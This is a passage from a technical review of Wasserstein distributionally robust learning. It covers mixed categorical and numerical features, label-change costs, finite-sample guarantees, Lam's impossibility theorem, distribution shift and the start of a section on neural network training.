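The norm penalty of the previous section is exact because the adversary can move numerical features as far as the budget allows. A categorical feature, such as blood type or job category, can only change to another value on a short list, which limits how much one change can affect a prediction. *Wasserstein Logistic Regression with Mixed Features* (Selvi, Belbasi and colleagues, 2022) extends robust logistic regression to data with both categorical and numerical features, and proves that the result is not a penalized logistic regression.

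### The model and how to solve it

Each case now has numerical features $x$, a list $c$ of $K$ categorical features and a label $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$. The cost of changing one case into another is

$$\|x-x'\|+d(c,c')+\kappa\cdot\mathbf 1[y\neq y'],\qquad d(c,c')=(\text{number of categorical features that differ})^{1/p}.$$

With $p=1$, the value in all their experiments, each changed category adds 1 to the distance between two data points, and a changed label adds $\kappa$. The Wasserstein ball is of type 1. The loss is the logistic loss of the score $\beta_0+\beta_x^\top x+\beta_c^\top c$. Each category has its own coefficient, except one reference category per feature.

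The duality formula, with $\lambda$ again the penalty per unit of transport, turns the robust problem into a convex program:

$$\min_{\beta,\lambda,s}\ \lambda r+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n s_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad
\begin{aligned}
s_i&\ge \ell_\beta(x_i,c,y_i)-\lambda\,d(c,c_i) &&\text{for all } i, c,\\
s_i&\ge \ell_\beta(x_i,c,-y_i)-\lambda\,d(c,c_i)-\lambda\kappa &&\text{for all } i, c,\\
\lambda&\ge\|\beta_x\|_*.
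\end{aligned}$$

The first two lines make $s_i$ at least as large as the most the adversary can gain from case $i$ by changing its categories and perhaps its label, minus the transport penalty. The last line stops the adversary from gaining by sending numerical features to infinity.

The difficulty is the number of combinations $c$. One of the benchmark datasets, on heart scans, has 22 binary features and therefore about 4.2 million combinations for every training case. But there is no need to check them all. If the adversary changes exactly $k$ features, the transport cost is fixed, and the logistic loss depends only on the margin, so the worst choice is the $k$ changes that lower the margin most. Sorting the features by how much changing each one lowers the margin identifies these changes and leaves only 23 candidates per case and label. Selvi and colleagues use this shortcut to prove that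 the problem can be solved in polynomial time, meaning that the computation grows only as a power of the problem's size. For arbitrary losses, they prove that the problem is NP-hard even with one training case, because finding the worst combination can then be as hard as integer programming.

In practice they start with a few constraints, solve the problem, add the constraints that the solution violates most, and repeat. On the heart scans this procedure took between 30 and 40 seconds on average, compared with less than a tenth of a second for ordinary logistic regression. On their slowest dataset it took more than an hour, compared with about four seconds.

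### Why no penalty on the coefficients reproduces it

The proof needs only one training case, with one numerical feature $x$, one binary feature at 0 and the label $-1$. Labels cannot change, and the radius is below 1. The adversary can spend the budget in two ways. Moving a sliver of probability far along the numerical feature adds up to $|\beta_x|$ to the loss per unit of cost. Switching the binary feature to 1 costs 1 and adds

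$$g=\ell_\beta(x,1,-1)-\ell_\beta(x,0,-1).$$

The adversary picks the better of the two moves, so the worst-case loss is the training loss plus $r\max\{g,|\beta_x|\}$, where $g$ depends on $x$. Take $\beta_x=0.5$, a coefficient of 2 on the binary feature, no intercept and a radius of 0.1. If $x=0$, the switch moves the score from 0 to 2, $g$ is 1.43, and the worst case adds 0.143. If $x=-10$, the switch moves the score from $-5$ to $-3$, where the logistic curve is almost flat. Then $g$ is 0.04, the numerical move is better, and the worst case adds 0.05. A penalty that depends only on the coefficients cannot equal both 0.143 and 0.05, because the coefficients are the same in both cases. Without the binary feature, there is no $g$, and the worst case adds the ordinary penalty $r|\beta_x|$.

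Belbasi, Selvi and Wiesemann (2023), in *It's All in the Mix*, proved a much broader version. It covers regression as well as classification, every convex loss with a finite Lipschitz constant that is not simply constant, and any number of training cases, as long as the data have at least one numerical and one categorical feature. It does require a large radius. Their proof takes one larger than the cost of changing all the categories of a case, and the worst-case loss is then

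$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ell_\beta(x_i,c_i,y_i)+rL\|\beta_x\|_*+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\max_c\big\{\ell_\beta(x_i,c,y_i)-\ell_\beta(x_i,c_i,y_i)-L\|\beta_x\|_*\,d(c,c_i)\big\}.$$

The middle term is the usual norm penalty, applied only to the numerical coefficients. The last term is the adversary's gain from changing categories instead, and it varies with the data. In the paper's benchmarks the radius never exceeds 0.1, while changing every category of a case moves it a distance of between 4 and 22. The general theorem therefore does not cover these radii, although the one-case example does.

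The equivalence fails because the features have a limited range, not because they are categorical, and it fails for the same reason for logistic loss with bounded numerical features. Belbasi and colleagues also prove that their model is equivalent to one with continuous features, if each 0-or-1 indicator may take any value between 0 and 1 and the distance is suitable. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Through the Lens of Structural Causal Models* (2025) gives a related result for models meant to treat people alike whatever their sensitive attributes, such as sex. If the attribute has a limited range, the worst-case loss is a norm penalty plus a worst-case risk over counterfactual values of the attribute. If the range is unlimited, the ordinary training loss replaces that risk, provided the attribute has no influence on the prediction.

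### Labels that can change at a price

A finite label price breaks the equality even when every feature is numerical. Switching the label of a case with margin $m_i$ raises its logistic loss by exactly $m_i$, because $\log(1+e^{m})-\log(1+e^{-m})=m$. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Distributionally Robust Logistic Regression*, accordingly found a worst-case loss of

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ell_\beta(x_i,y_i)+\min_{\lambda\ge\|\beta\|_*}\Big\{\lambda r+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\max(0,\,m_i-\lambda\kappa)\Big\}.$$

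Suppose the coefficient norm is 2, the radius is 0.05, and changing a label counts as a distance of 1. The norm penalty alone would be 0.10. If a tenth of the cases have a margin of 5 and the rest have margins of at most 2, the adversary can increase the loss more by relabeling half of that tenth, which adds 0.05 × 5 = 0.25. If the tenth had margins of 3, the same coefficients would add 0.15. The extra penalty falls on confident correct predictions because a wrong label increases their loss most.

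Making the transport cost of changing a label infinite removes the extra term and restores the norm penalty. It also keeps the overall distribution of labels exactly as it was in the sample, as Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani (2017) explained in *Regularization via Mass Transportation*, where they called this assumption counterintuitive. In 2015, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues had taken an infinite cost to mean that the features determine the label and that every recorded label is correct, a belief they thought untenable in most applications. That interpretation is too strong, because the adversary can still move two cases with different labels to the same features. *Private and Distributionally Robust Federated Multiclass Classification* (2026) still uses a finite label cost of the same form.

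### A binary feature with the value 15,312

Selvi and colleagues use a simulation to argue against treating a binary feature as a number to avoid these difficulties. One feature $z$ is either $-1$ or $+1$, and the label follows a logistic model with a true coefficient of 1, so the label matches the feature 73 percent of the time. They fit one robust model that restricts $z$ to its two values and another that lets $z$ be any number and measures distance as half the change in $z$. Switching $z$ from $-1$ to $+1$ is therefore a distance of 1 in both models, as is changing a label.

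With 250 cases and a radius of $1/(2\sqrt{250})$, about 0.032, the worst case computed for the second model puts a probability of two millionths on a feature value of 15,312. This is the escape of mass described in the previous section, and the exact value depends on the tolerance at which the computation stopped, which was 0.001. By the same formula, a tolerance of 0.0001 would have given about 158,000.

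Selvi and colleagues also fitted both models to 2,000 simulated datasets at each of several sample sizes. The second model shrank its estimates so much that, at every sample size, the true coefficient of 1 lay outside the range from the 15th to the 85th percentile of those estimates. They attribute this shrinkage to the nonsensical worst cases.

But in this example both models are penalized logistic regressions. In the first, switching the feature of a correctly predicted case adds $|\beta|$ to its loss at a transport cost of 1, and no other change adds more loss for the same cost, so the penalty is $r|\beta|$ as long as the share of correct predictions is at least $r$. In the second, one unit of transport cost moves the feature by 2, so the penalty is $2r|\beta|$. The models differ only by this factor of two in the penalty weight, so halving the radius of the second would make their estimates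 equal. If the label matches the feature in 73.1 percent of 250 cases, the estimates without that adjustment are about 0.84 and 0.70.

The factor also explains why more data do not help. At this radius the second penalty lowers the fitted probability of a match by $1/\sqrt n$, while the standard deviation of the observed share of matches is about $0.44/\sqrt n$. Both shrink at the same rate, so the typical estimate approaches 1 as the sample grows but stays more than two standard deviations too low. A modeller who chose the radius by cross-validation could avoid this bias without taking the two values into account.

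With many features, one change of radius may no longer be enough. Belbasi and colleagues simulated datasets of 20 cases and 20 binary features, using six losses and a cross-validated radius. The average test loss tended to fall as they treated more features as binary. This is better evidence for the mixed-feature model than the value 15,312.

### Error rates on benchmark data

Selvi and colleagues tested the model on 14 datasets with only categorical features, from 148 to 6,590 cases, and on five with both categorical and numerical features, all from a public repository at the University of California, Irvine. Their baselines were plain logistic regression, lasso-penalized logistic regression, and two earlier Wasserstein methods that treat all features as numerical. They randomly split each dataset into 80 percent for training and 20 percent for testing, 100 times for the categorical datasets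 and 20 times for the mixed ones. They chose the radius, from values between 0 and 1, and the lasso weight by five-fold cross-validation on the training data. They ran the robust model with weights of 1 and $K$ on label changes.

The extended study tested three losses for each kind of task on eight classification and seven regression datasets, each at full size and with half the cases, over 100 random splits. Its penalized baseline was ridge regularization. It used cross-validation to choose the radius from four values and the weight on label changes from 1, $K$ and infinity.

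The table counts how often the mixed-feature model with no added penalty had a lower, equal or higher published test error than the penalized baseline.

| Study and data | Baseline | Lower | Equal | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selvi and colleagues, categorical, label price 1 | Lasso | 8 | 0 | 6 |
| Same data, label price $K$ | Lasso | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| Same study, mixed features, label price 1 | Lasso | 3 | 0 | 2 |
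| Same data, label price $K$ | Lasso | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Belbasi and colleagues, classification, full size | Ridge | 18 | 3 | 3 |
| Same data, half the cases | Ridge | 12 | 3 | 9 |
| Same study, regression, full size | Ridge | 12 | 1 | 8 |
| Same data, half the cases | Ridge | 13 | 0 | 8 |

The robust model wins more often than it loses, but four of its ten wins on categorical data at the label price $K$ are by 0.05 percentage points or less. Its largest win is on the Hayes-Roth data, with an error rate of 16.09 percent against 18.66 for the lasso. Its largest loss, which is bigger than the ten wins combined, is on a dataset of hearing disorders with 226 cases and 92 category coefficients, where its error rate was 14.40 percent against 3.11 for the lasso. When Selvi and colleagues added a lasso penalty to the robust model, its error rate there fell to 3.91 percent, and to 2.80 at a label price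 of 1. On these data, robustness alone did not match the lasso, which can set coefficients to zero.

Selvi and colleagues summarize the results more favourably. At least one of their methods has the lowest error, alone or tied, on 12 of the 14 categorical datasets. However, they tested four versions, two of them with a lasso penalty, and counted whichever did best on the test data. They acknowledge that their significance tests are only approximate, because the tests treat overlapping random splits as independent.

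Belbasi and colleagues observe that their models tend to do better when data are scarce. In classification, though, their record against ridge falls from 18 wins and 3 losses on the full data to 12 and 9 on half of it. It is also unclear whether the handling of categories explains the wins. With logistic loss, the largest advantage over ridge was on half of the heart-scan data, where the mixed-feature model had 19.44 percent error and ridge had 23.34. The robust model that treats every feature as numerical had 19.66 percent there, and on the full heart-scan data it beat the mixed-feature model, 17.93 percent to 18.40. Most of the gain over ridge on the half-size data must therefore come from something the two robust models share, such as the weight they give to label changes or the choice of norm.

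In all of these tests, the training and test cases come from the same distribution. Selvi and colleagues split each dataset at random, and where a dataset came with a separate test set, they merged the two parts first. The experiments therefore measure protection against overfitting but not against distribution shift.

### What counts as a regularizer

The non-equivalence theorems show that no single function of the coefficients can be added to the training loss to give the robust objective for every dataset. For any one dataset, such a function does exist, because it can be defined as the worst-case loss minus the training loss. If a regularizer may depend on the data, then every robust objective is a regularized one, and the equivalence holds trivially.

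The narrow definition has the opposite fault, because it excludes methods that everyone calls regularization. For example, many modellers divide each feature by its standard deviation before applying the lasso, which makes the penalty depend on the data when it is written in the original units. The definition also excludes the worst-case squared error of the previous section. Expanding the square gives the mean squared error plus $2r\|\beta\|_*$ times the root mean squared error plus $r^2\|\beta\|_*^2$, and the middle term depends on the data through the training error. This is not a regularized objective under the theorems' definition, yet the lasso produces the same models. A proof that two objectives differ in form therefore does not show that their solutions differ. In the mixed-feature case, the evidence that the models differ comes from their error rates, such as 14.40 percent against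 3.11 percent.

Advocates of the method have used the word "regularization" broadly. The 2015 paper calls the extra term for label changes a "complementary regularization term", and Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues (2017) call the whole worst-case problem a new regularized learning model.

A new objective does not in itself give a stronger guarantee, since the convex program above also gives the exact worst-case loss of a lasso or ridge model once its coefficients are fixed. When labels cannot change and changing a category counts as a distance of 1, the worst-case loss is at most the training loss plus $r$ times the larger of the dual norm of the numerical coefficients and the biggest change in score from switching any one category. This added penalty depends only on the coefficients, and the bound holds for every dataset. In the one-case example the penalty is 0.2, while the exact worst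 cases add 0.143 and 0.05.

The mixed-feature analysis makes the certificate more precise. In another one-feature example, Belbasi and colleagues hold the coefficient at 1 and use hinge loss, with an average training loss of 0.41. As the radius increases, the worst-case loss grows without limit if the feature can be any number, but never exceeds 2 if the feature can only be $-1$ or $+1$. But both studies compare test errors, not worst-case losses, so they don't show how much lower the robust model's certificate is than the one for a lasso or ridge model.

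The theoretical bound for same-source data also does not apply to the cross-validated radii. Selvi and colleagues give a radius to which it does apply. How fast that radius shrinks with the sample size $n$ depends only on the number of numerical features, because categories take only finitely many values. It shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$ with no numerical features, but like $n^{-1/20}$ with 19, as in one of their mixed datasets, where halving it takes about a million times as much data.

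## Decisions from a finite sample: a valid bound without a better decision

Suppose someone has the data 1, 2, 3 and 6 and must predict the next value from the same source with a single number. The loss is the squared error. Empirical risk minimization picks the sample mean, 3, whose average loss on the data is 3.5. For a type 2 ball of radius $r$, the argument for squared error in linear regression also gives the worst-case loss of any estimate $\theta$:

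$$\sup_{Q:\ W_2(Q,\hat P_4)\le r}\mathbb{E}_Q\big[(z-\theta)^2\big]=\left(\sqrt{\frac14\sum_{i=1}^4(z_i-\theta)^2}+r\right)^2.$$

Only the square root depends on $\theta$, and it is smallest at $\theta = 3$, so the best estimate is 3 at every radius. But the bound on its loss rises from 3.5 at radius 0 to about 5.62 at radius 0.5 and 8.24 at radius 1.

At radius 0.5, the adversary moves each value 27 percent farther from 3, giving about 0.47, 1.73, 3 and 6.80. The mean remains 3, so a forecaster who knew this distribution would still predict 3. If every value in deployment is instead 0.5 higher than in the sample, that distribution is also in the ball, and the estimate of 3 has a loss of 3.75, well within the bound. An estimate of 3.5 would have a loss of 3.5, but the robust method does not choose it at any radius.

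The newsvendor's problem has the same feature. Each unsold copy costs $h$ and each missed sale costs a larger amount $b$. If demand has no upper limit, the worst-case loss over a type 1 ball is the average loss on the sample plus $rb$ for any order quantity, so the robust method picks the same order as empirical risk minimization. In such problems the robust method can add only the bound, and its value depends on how large a radius the bound needs and whether other methods can supply the same bound.

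### The radius that covers the source

The same-source certificate of Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, introduced in the first section, requires a radius large enough for the ball around the sample to contain the source distribution with probability $1-\alpha$. When the ball contains that distribution, the bound holds for all decisions at once, including the one chosen from the data, so the optimizer's curse does not invalidate it.

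The difficulty is that covering the source can require a large radius. When each case consists of $d$ numbers and $d$ is above 2, the required radius shrinks only like $n^{-1/d}$ as the sample size $n$ grows. Halving it takes $2^d$ times as much data, or 32 times as much in five dimensions and 1,024 times as much in ten.

A ten-dimensional grid shows why. With two points along each side of a cube, the grid has 1,024 points. Halving the spacing doubles the number along each side, which multiplies the total by 1,024. A transport plan that turns a sample into a continuous distribution has to move probability from the sample points into the gaps between them, and as points are added, those gaps shrink at the same rate as the grid spacing. A sharper proof can't improve on this rate, because it is essentially the best possible, as Kuhn and colleagues note in their 2019 tutorial.

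They also note that covering the source is sufficient for the guarantee but not necessary. The type 1 distance is the largest difference between two distributions' averages of any function with a Lipschitz constant of 1. A modeller needs the averages to agree only for the losses of the models under consideration, usually a far smaller set. The max-sliced bound for the square-root lasso uses this for linear predictors.

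### Three routes to a smaller radius

Gao (2020), in *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, proves that a radius of order $n^{-1/2}$, apart from logarithmic factors, is enough for general losses if the bound may include a small remainder. With high probability, the true loss of every model is at most its worst-case loss plus a term of order $1/n$. The proof does not ask whether the ball contains the source. It shows that the gap between a model's true loss and its training loss depends on how much the loss varies as the data move. For type 1 this variation is the Lipschitz constant of the loss. For type 2 it is the root mean square of the loss's gradient with respect to the data. Writing $V(\beta)$ for the variation, the result is

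$$\text{true loss}\ \le\ \text{training loss}+\frac{c}{\sqrt n}\,V(\beta)+\text{a term of order }\frac1n.$$

In the four-point example, the gradient of the squared error at $\theta=3$ has a root mean square of about 3.74. At radius 0.5, the penalized formula gives 3.5 + 0.5 × 3.74 = 5.37, but the exact worst case is 5.62. The remainder is $r^2=0.25$. If $r$ shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$, the remainder shrinks like $1/n$. Gao's assumptions limit the tails of the source distribution and the complexity of the set of models. They also require losses with a bounded slope or, for type 2, a gradient that does not change too abruptly.

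In *Exact Generalization Guarantees for (Regularized) Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Models*, Azizian, Iutzeler and Malick (2023) remove the remainder for type 2 balls. They assume that the data lie in a closed, bounded and convex set, that the losses are twice differentiable with well-behaved derivatives, and that no loss in the class has a gradient of zero at almost every case. The radius must be at least of order $n^{-1/2}$ and at most about half of a critical radius. At the critical radius, the adversary can move every case to the point where the loss is highest for some model in the class. The worst-case loss of that model is then the highest possible loss and no longer depends on the data.

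Their result also allows a radius that stays fixed as the sample grows. If the minimal radius is $r_n$ and the modeller chooses a larger radius $r$, the bound covers every test distribution within a distance of $\sqrt{r(r-r_n)}$ of the source. With $r_n=0.05$ and $r=0.3$, it covers shifts of up to 0.27. Most other results at this rate lack such a guarantee against shift. But the guarantee is a bound on the loss, as in the example at the start, and does not imply that another model would do worse.

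Le and Malick extend the exact bound to almost any continuous transport cost and to losses with kinks, such as hinge loss and the losses of most neural networks. The data must still lie in a bounded set, and the set of models must have finite entropy, a measure of how many clearly different loss functions it contains. Their radius limits the average transport cost itself, without taking a root, so if the cost is the squared distance, a radius that shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$ corresponds to a type 2 radius that shrinks like $n^{-1/4}$. Halving the type 2 radius then takes sixteen times the data.

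The constants are also large. The radius must exceed $A/\sqrt n$, where

$$A=48\Big(M+\frac1{\lambda_0}\Big)\Big(I+\frac2{\lambda_0}\Big)+\frac{2M}{\lambda_0}\sqrt{2\log\frac2\alpha}.$$

Here $M$ is the largest loss, $I$ is the entropy and $\lambda_0$ is a lower bound on the multiplier for the transport constraint in the duality formula. If all three equal 1 and $\alpha=0.05$, then $A$ is about 293, and a radius of 0.1 needs more than 8 million cases. For logistic regression, the lower bound that Le and Malick can prove for $\lambda_0$ falls exponentially with the size of the data and coefficients, which makes $A$ larger still. They list the constants among their work's limitations and say that choosing the radius efficiently remains an open practical problem. The theorems therefore establish a rate but seldom give a practical radius.

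### The same guarantee without the game

Standard learning theory shows that, with high probability, the true and training losses of every model in a suitable class differ by at most a known multiple of $n^{-1/2}$. Adding that multiple to the training loss as a margin therefore gives an upper bound on the true loss with no residual term. The margin depends on the same things as $A$: the largest loss, the entropy of the class and the confidence level. Le and Malick describe exact bounds as "out of reach of ERM-based models", where ERM is empirical risk minimization. This is true of the training loss alone, which is too low to be an upper bound, but not of the training loss plus the margin.

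Penalized training has such bounds as well. Wang and Wang (2022) observe in *Distributional Robustness Bounds Generalization Errors* that a regularized objective can itself be a probabilistic upper bound on the true loss. Gao explicitly gives a bound of this kind and presents it as a guarantee for Lipschitz and gradient penalties as much as for robust training. For type 1 balls, no new theorem is needed, because the Lipschitz-penalized objective is never below the worst-case loss and is therefore a valid bound whenever the worst-case loss is.

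The robust theorems also hold for all models at once, so the worst-case loss of a model trained without a penalty bounds its expected loss with the same confidence.

The simplest standard bound adds the same margin to every model's training loss, so minimizing the bound is the same as minimizing the training loss. Gao's bound uses a margin proportional to $V(\beta)$, which is smaller for models with flatter losses and can change which model has the lowest bound. This is a reason to penalize steepness that doesn't depend on assuming an adversary.

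### Lam's impossibility theorem

A smaller upper bound on a decision's loss does not necessarily mean a smaller loss. *On the Impossibility of Statistically Improving Empirical Optimization* (Lam, 2021) compares decisions by their optimality gap, which is the true loss of the chosen decision minus the lowest true loss any decision could have. Test data come from the same distribution as the training data.

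Let $\lambda$ be the strength of a penalty or the size of a ball, so that $\lambda=0$ gives empirical risk minimization. Lam assumes that the number of coefficients stays fixed while the sample grows, that the chosen decision responds smoothly to the data and to $\lambda$, and that $\lambda$ goes to zero. The chosen decision $\hat x$ then differs from the best one, $x^*$, by approximately

$$\hat x-x^*\approx\frac{Y}{\sqrt n}+\lambda K.$$

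The first part is sampling error, with $Y$ normally distributed around zero. The second is the pull of the penalty or the adversary, in a fixed direction $K$. Near the best decision the true loss is bowl-shaped, with curvature $H$, so the optimality gap is approximately

$$\frac{1}{2n}Y^\top HY+\frac{\lambda^2}{2}K^\top HK+\frac{\lambda}{\sqrt n}K^\top HY.$$

Empirical risk minimization has only the first term. The second term is a bias that is never negative, and the third is extra variability that is as likely to help as to hurt. If $\lambda$ shrinks faster than $n^{-1/2}$, both extra terms become negligible and the methods perform alike. If it shrinks more slowly, the bias dominates and the penalized decision is worse. If it shrinks at exactly that rate, all three terms matter, and the penalized decision's gap is larger on average and more spread out.

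Lam's conclusion covers the whole distribution of the gap, not only its average. Suppose a penalty never falls as the gap grows, and each equal increase in the gap adds at least as much penalty as the one before. In the limit, the average penalty under empirical risk minimization is no higher than under any of these alternatives. Economists call this relation second-order stochastic dominance.

Suppose a source has mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and we estimate the mean from 100 cases under squared loss. A ridge penalty of weight 0.05 divides the sample mean by 1.05. If the sample mean is 1.1, the penalty moves the estimate to 1.048 and reduces its squared error from 0.010 to 0.002. If the sample mean is 0.9, the penalty moves the estimate to 0.857 and raises its squared error from 0.010 to 0.020. Averaged over all samples, the squared error is 0.0113 with the penalty and 0.0100 without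 it.

A weaker penalty can lower the average gap slightly. A weight of 0.01 lowers it by 1 percent, to 0.0099. This does not contradict the theorem, which concerns the part of the gap that shrinks like $1/n$, because the gain shrinks like $1/n^2$. Lam regards improvements of this size as negligible when there are few coefficients.

The theorem covers ordinary penalties, balls based on divergences such as Kullback-Leibler, and type 1 Wasserstein balls when the loss is convex in the data and the data can take any value. The Wasserstein result follows from the one for penalties, because in that setting the robust objective is the training loss plus a Lipschitz penalty. For other types of Wasserstein ball, Lam gives only a sketch, based on the penalty that approximates the worst case at small radii. The proof uses the gradient of the penalty at the best decision, so it doesn't directly cover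 a lasso-type penalty when some of the best coefficients are zero, because the sum of absolute coefficients has no gradient there. The theorem also requires that the pull $K$ affect the loss. In the four-point example $K$ is zero, so the two methods tie.

### Replies to Lam

**A reliable bound is useful even if the decision is the same.** Lam accepts this for high-stakes decisions, where someone may need a dependable upper estimate of the loss. The four-point example shows why the training loss is not enough. With four draws from a source with variance $\sigma^2$, the sample mean has an average loss of $0.75\sigma^2$ on those draws and $1.25\sigma^2$ on new data. Multiplying the training loss of 3.5 by 5/3 therefore gives an estimate of 5.83 for new data. The robust bound of 5.62 at radius 0.5 is slightly below this estimate, and the radius would have to be at least 0.54 to reach it.

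The correction by 5/3 uses no ball, but it estimates the average rather than giving a bound with a stated confidence. To get such a bound, a modeller can train on half of the data and evaluate the result on the other half, which leaves less data for each step. *Robust Sample Average Approximation* (2014) describes this split as an existing alternative to its own robust method.

*A Pareto Dominance Principle for Data-Driven Optimization* (2020) makes the stronger claim that robust optimization is, in a rigorous statistical sense, the optimal way to turn data into decisions. This is compatible with Lam's theorem because the two results use different criteria. Lam ranks decisions by their true loss, while the 2020 paper's criterion is the lowest reported loss, subject to a limit on how often the true loss exceeds it, an event called out-of-sample disappointment. The best set of distributions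 under this criterion depends on the process that generates the data, so the result does not single out Wasserstein balls.

**The loss may vary less from case to case.** Jun-ya Gotoh, Michael Kim and Andrew Lim studied robust problems in which the adversary reweights the training cases. As Lam summarizes their argument, a small amount of robustness $\lambda$ raises the average loss in proportion to $\lambda^2$ but lowers the variance of the loss across cases in proportion to $\lambda$. If both constants of proportionality were 1, $\lambda=0.1$ would raise the average loss by 0.01 and lower the variance by 0.1. Lam answers that a decision maker who dislikes variation should include that dislike in the loss function from the start, and that the variation largely averages out when a decision applies to many future cases. Lam's answer is weaker for a decision taken once, or when a few very bad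 outcomes matter in themselves. But a modeller can also penalize the variance directly, which these robust objectives approximately do for small $\lambda$.

Lam's theorem describes a limit. *A data-driven approach to beating SAA out-of-sample* (Gotoh, Kim and Lim, 2021) shows that with a finite sample it is generally possible to improve on empirical risk minimization, also called sample average approximation (SAA). But the improvement may require optimism instead of robustness. In the optimistic version, the reweighting favours the decision maker.

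With the data 1, 2, 3 and 6, a reweighting adversary puts more weight on the 6, where the loss is largest, and pushes the estimate above the sample mean of 3, while an optimistic helper puts less weight on the 6 and pushes the estimate below 3. One of these directions usually lowers the average loss across samples, but which one depends on the unknown source. Gotoh and colleagues also prove that the optimistic decision is always more sensitive to errors in the distribution than the one from empirical risk minimization. Choosing the direction by performance on data from the same source could therefore make the decision less robust.

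The ridge penalty can reduce the average gap substantially when data are scarce. In the ridge example, with mean and standard deviation both 1, the best weight is $1/n$, which lowers the average gap from $1/n$ to $1/(n+1)$. That is a 20 percent reduction with four cases, 9 percent with ten and 1 percent with a hundred. The best weight depends on the unknown mean, so a modeller would have to guess or estimate it. The type 2 ball from the start of this section offers no gain at any sample size, because it never moves the estimate.

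At moderate sample sizes, small changes in the data can also cause large changes in the decision that empirical risk minimization picks, according to *Robust Sample Average Approximation*. The paper's robust alternative considers all distributions that pass a statistical test on the sample. It is more stable and has a finite-sample guarantee. Michaud named a similar problem in portfolio selection "error maximization" in 1989, as Kuhn and colleagues recount in their 2024 survey.

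Models may have many coefficients, but Lam keeps their number fixed. When the loss is the negative log-likelihood of a correct model with $d$ coefficients, the average gap of empirical risk minimization is about $d/(2n)$. With 20 coefficients and 10,000 cases, the gap is 0.001, which leaves little room for improvement. With 200 coefficients and 400 cases, the formula gives 0.25, but the approximation behind the theorem is no longer reliable. In such problems, penalties like the lasso are known to help when most of the true coefficients are zero. Lam grants that some Wasserstein methods share this benefit, but they do so because they are equivalent to those penalties.

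### Test data from another source

All of these comparisons change if the test data come from a different distribution than the training data. With enough training data, empirical risk minimization finds the best decision for the training distribution, and so does any robust method whose radius shrinks to zero. But that decision may be poor for the population the model will be used on.

Li and colleagues analysed this situation in August 2026, for bounded data and a bounded loss with a common Lipschitz constant $L$. The first section described their bounds in words. With $D$ for the type 1 distance from source to deployment, and $\Lambda_r$ for the amount by which the worst case in a ball of radius $r$ around the source raises the loss of the source's best model, the part that differs between the methods is

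$$LD\ \text{ for empirical risk minimization},\qquad L\max(0,D-r)+\Lambda_r\ \text{ for the robust model}.$$

Both bounds also include a sampling error of order $n^{-1/2}$ and the difference between the best attainable losses in the two places, which does not depend on the method. Earlier bounds for robust training only grew with the radius. This one can fall as the radius grows towards $D$, so it can reflect a benefit from robustness as well as a harm.

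Suppose that the steepest loss in the class rises by 10 per unit of distance, that the loss of the source's best model rises by 2, and that $D=0.3$. The shift then adds 3 to the bound for empirical risk minimization and at most 0.6 to the bound for a robust model with a radius of 0.3. Most of the robust model's apparent advantage comes from using the steepest model's slope in the bound for empirical risk minimization. The shift can raise the loss of the source's best model by at most 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 as well.

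This is true in general. The robust bound is lowest when $r=D$, where the shift contributes $\Lambda_D$. The model that is best on the source distribution satisfies the same bound, because the deployment distribution lies within a distance $D$ of the source and $\Lambda_D$ is defined to cover such shifts. Under conditions that Li and colleagues add for a later comparison, empirical risk minimization converges to that model as the sample grows, so the two methods have the same guarantee in the limit. In a small sample, empirical risk minimization may pick a much steeper model. Robust training can prevent that, but so can an ordinary penalty on steepness.

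In their example from the first section, with the loss $|1-xz|$ and $z$ always 1 in the source data, the bounds differ even less. If $z$ equals $a$ in deployment, the shift contributes $|a-1|$ for empirical risk minimization and the larger of $|a-1|$ and $r$ for the robust method, so the robust bound is never lower. The worst-case loss is $(1-x)+rx$, an ordinary penalized objective, so the decision stays at $x=1$ until the radius $r$ reaches 1 and then jumps to $x=0$.

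Li and colleagues also study robust satisficing, which does change the decision in this example. The modeller accepts a training loss up to $\epsilon$ above the minimum, and the method finds the decision whose expected loss rises above that level most slowly per unit of Wasserstein distance. Here it picks $x=1-\epsilon$. With $\epsilon=0.2$, the loss in deployment is 0.2 if $z$ is 1.5 and 0.6 if $z$ is 0.5, compared with 0.5 in both cases for the other two methods. For convex losses and unlimited data, robust satisficing amounts to minimizing the Lipschitz constant subject to a cap on the training loss, which is regularization written as a constraint.

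Whether the change helps therefore depends on the direction of the shift, which the modeller cannot learn from the source data. Li and colleagues note that reliable learning under arbitrary unknown shifts is generally impossible, and compare the methods only where the modeller already knows the size or direction of the shift, as in the clinical-trial case below.

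## Neural networks: a certificate for small radii and its link to gradient penalties

In a linear model, the same shift changes every case's score by the same amount, so a norm of the coefficients can replace the adversary. A neural network has nonlinear activation functions, so its loss may be flat around one training case and steep around another. Finding the worst case then means searching for the highest loss near every training case. Sinha and colleagues made this search manageable in 2017, but only for an adversary who stays close to the data.

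### A price instead of a radius

The duality formula in the first section charges the adversary $\lambda$ per unit of transport and then looks for the $\lambda$ that gives the lowest bound. Sinha and colleagues fix $\lambda$ in advance and drop that search. Labels cannot change, and the transport cost is usually the squared straight-line distance. The training objective is then

$$\min_\beta\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\phi_\lambda(\beta;z_i),\qquad \phi_\lambda(\beta;z_i)=\sup_z\big[\ell_\beta(z)-\lambda\|z-z_i\|^2\big].$$

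The algorithm draws a training case $z_i$ and, starting from it, runs gradient ascent on the function in square brackets, for 15 steps in the experiments. It then adjusts the coefficients to lower the loss at the resulting point, and draws the next case from the original data. The adjustment can treat the moved point as fixed because, at a maximum, a small change of position leaves the function's value almost unchanged. The effect of the new coefficients on the adversary's choice therefore does not matter to first order. The procedure takes 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training.

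The modeller no longer chooses the radius, which is instead calculated at the end as the square root of the average squared distance that the training cases moved. Bai, He and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, point out that a fixed penalty coefficient may be optimal for some radius but far from optimal for the one the modeller wanted.

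### Why the price has to be high

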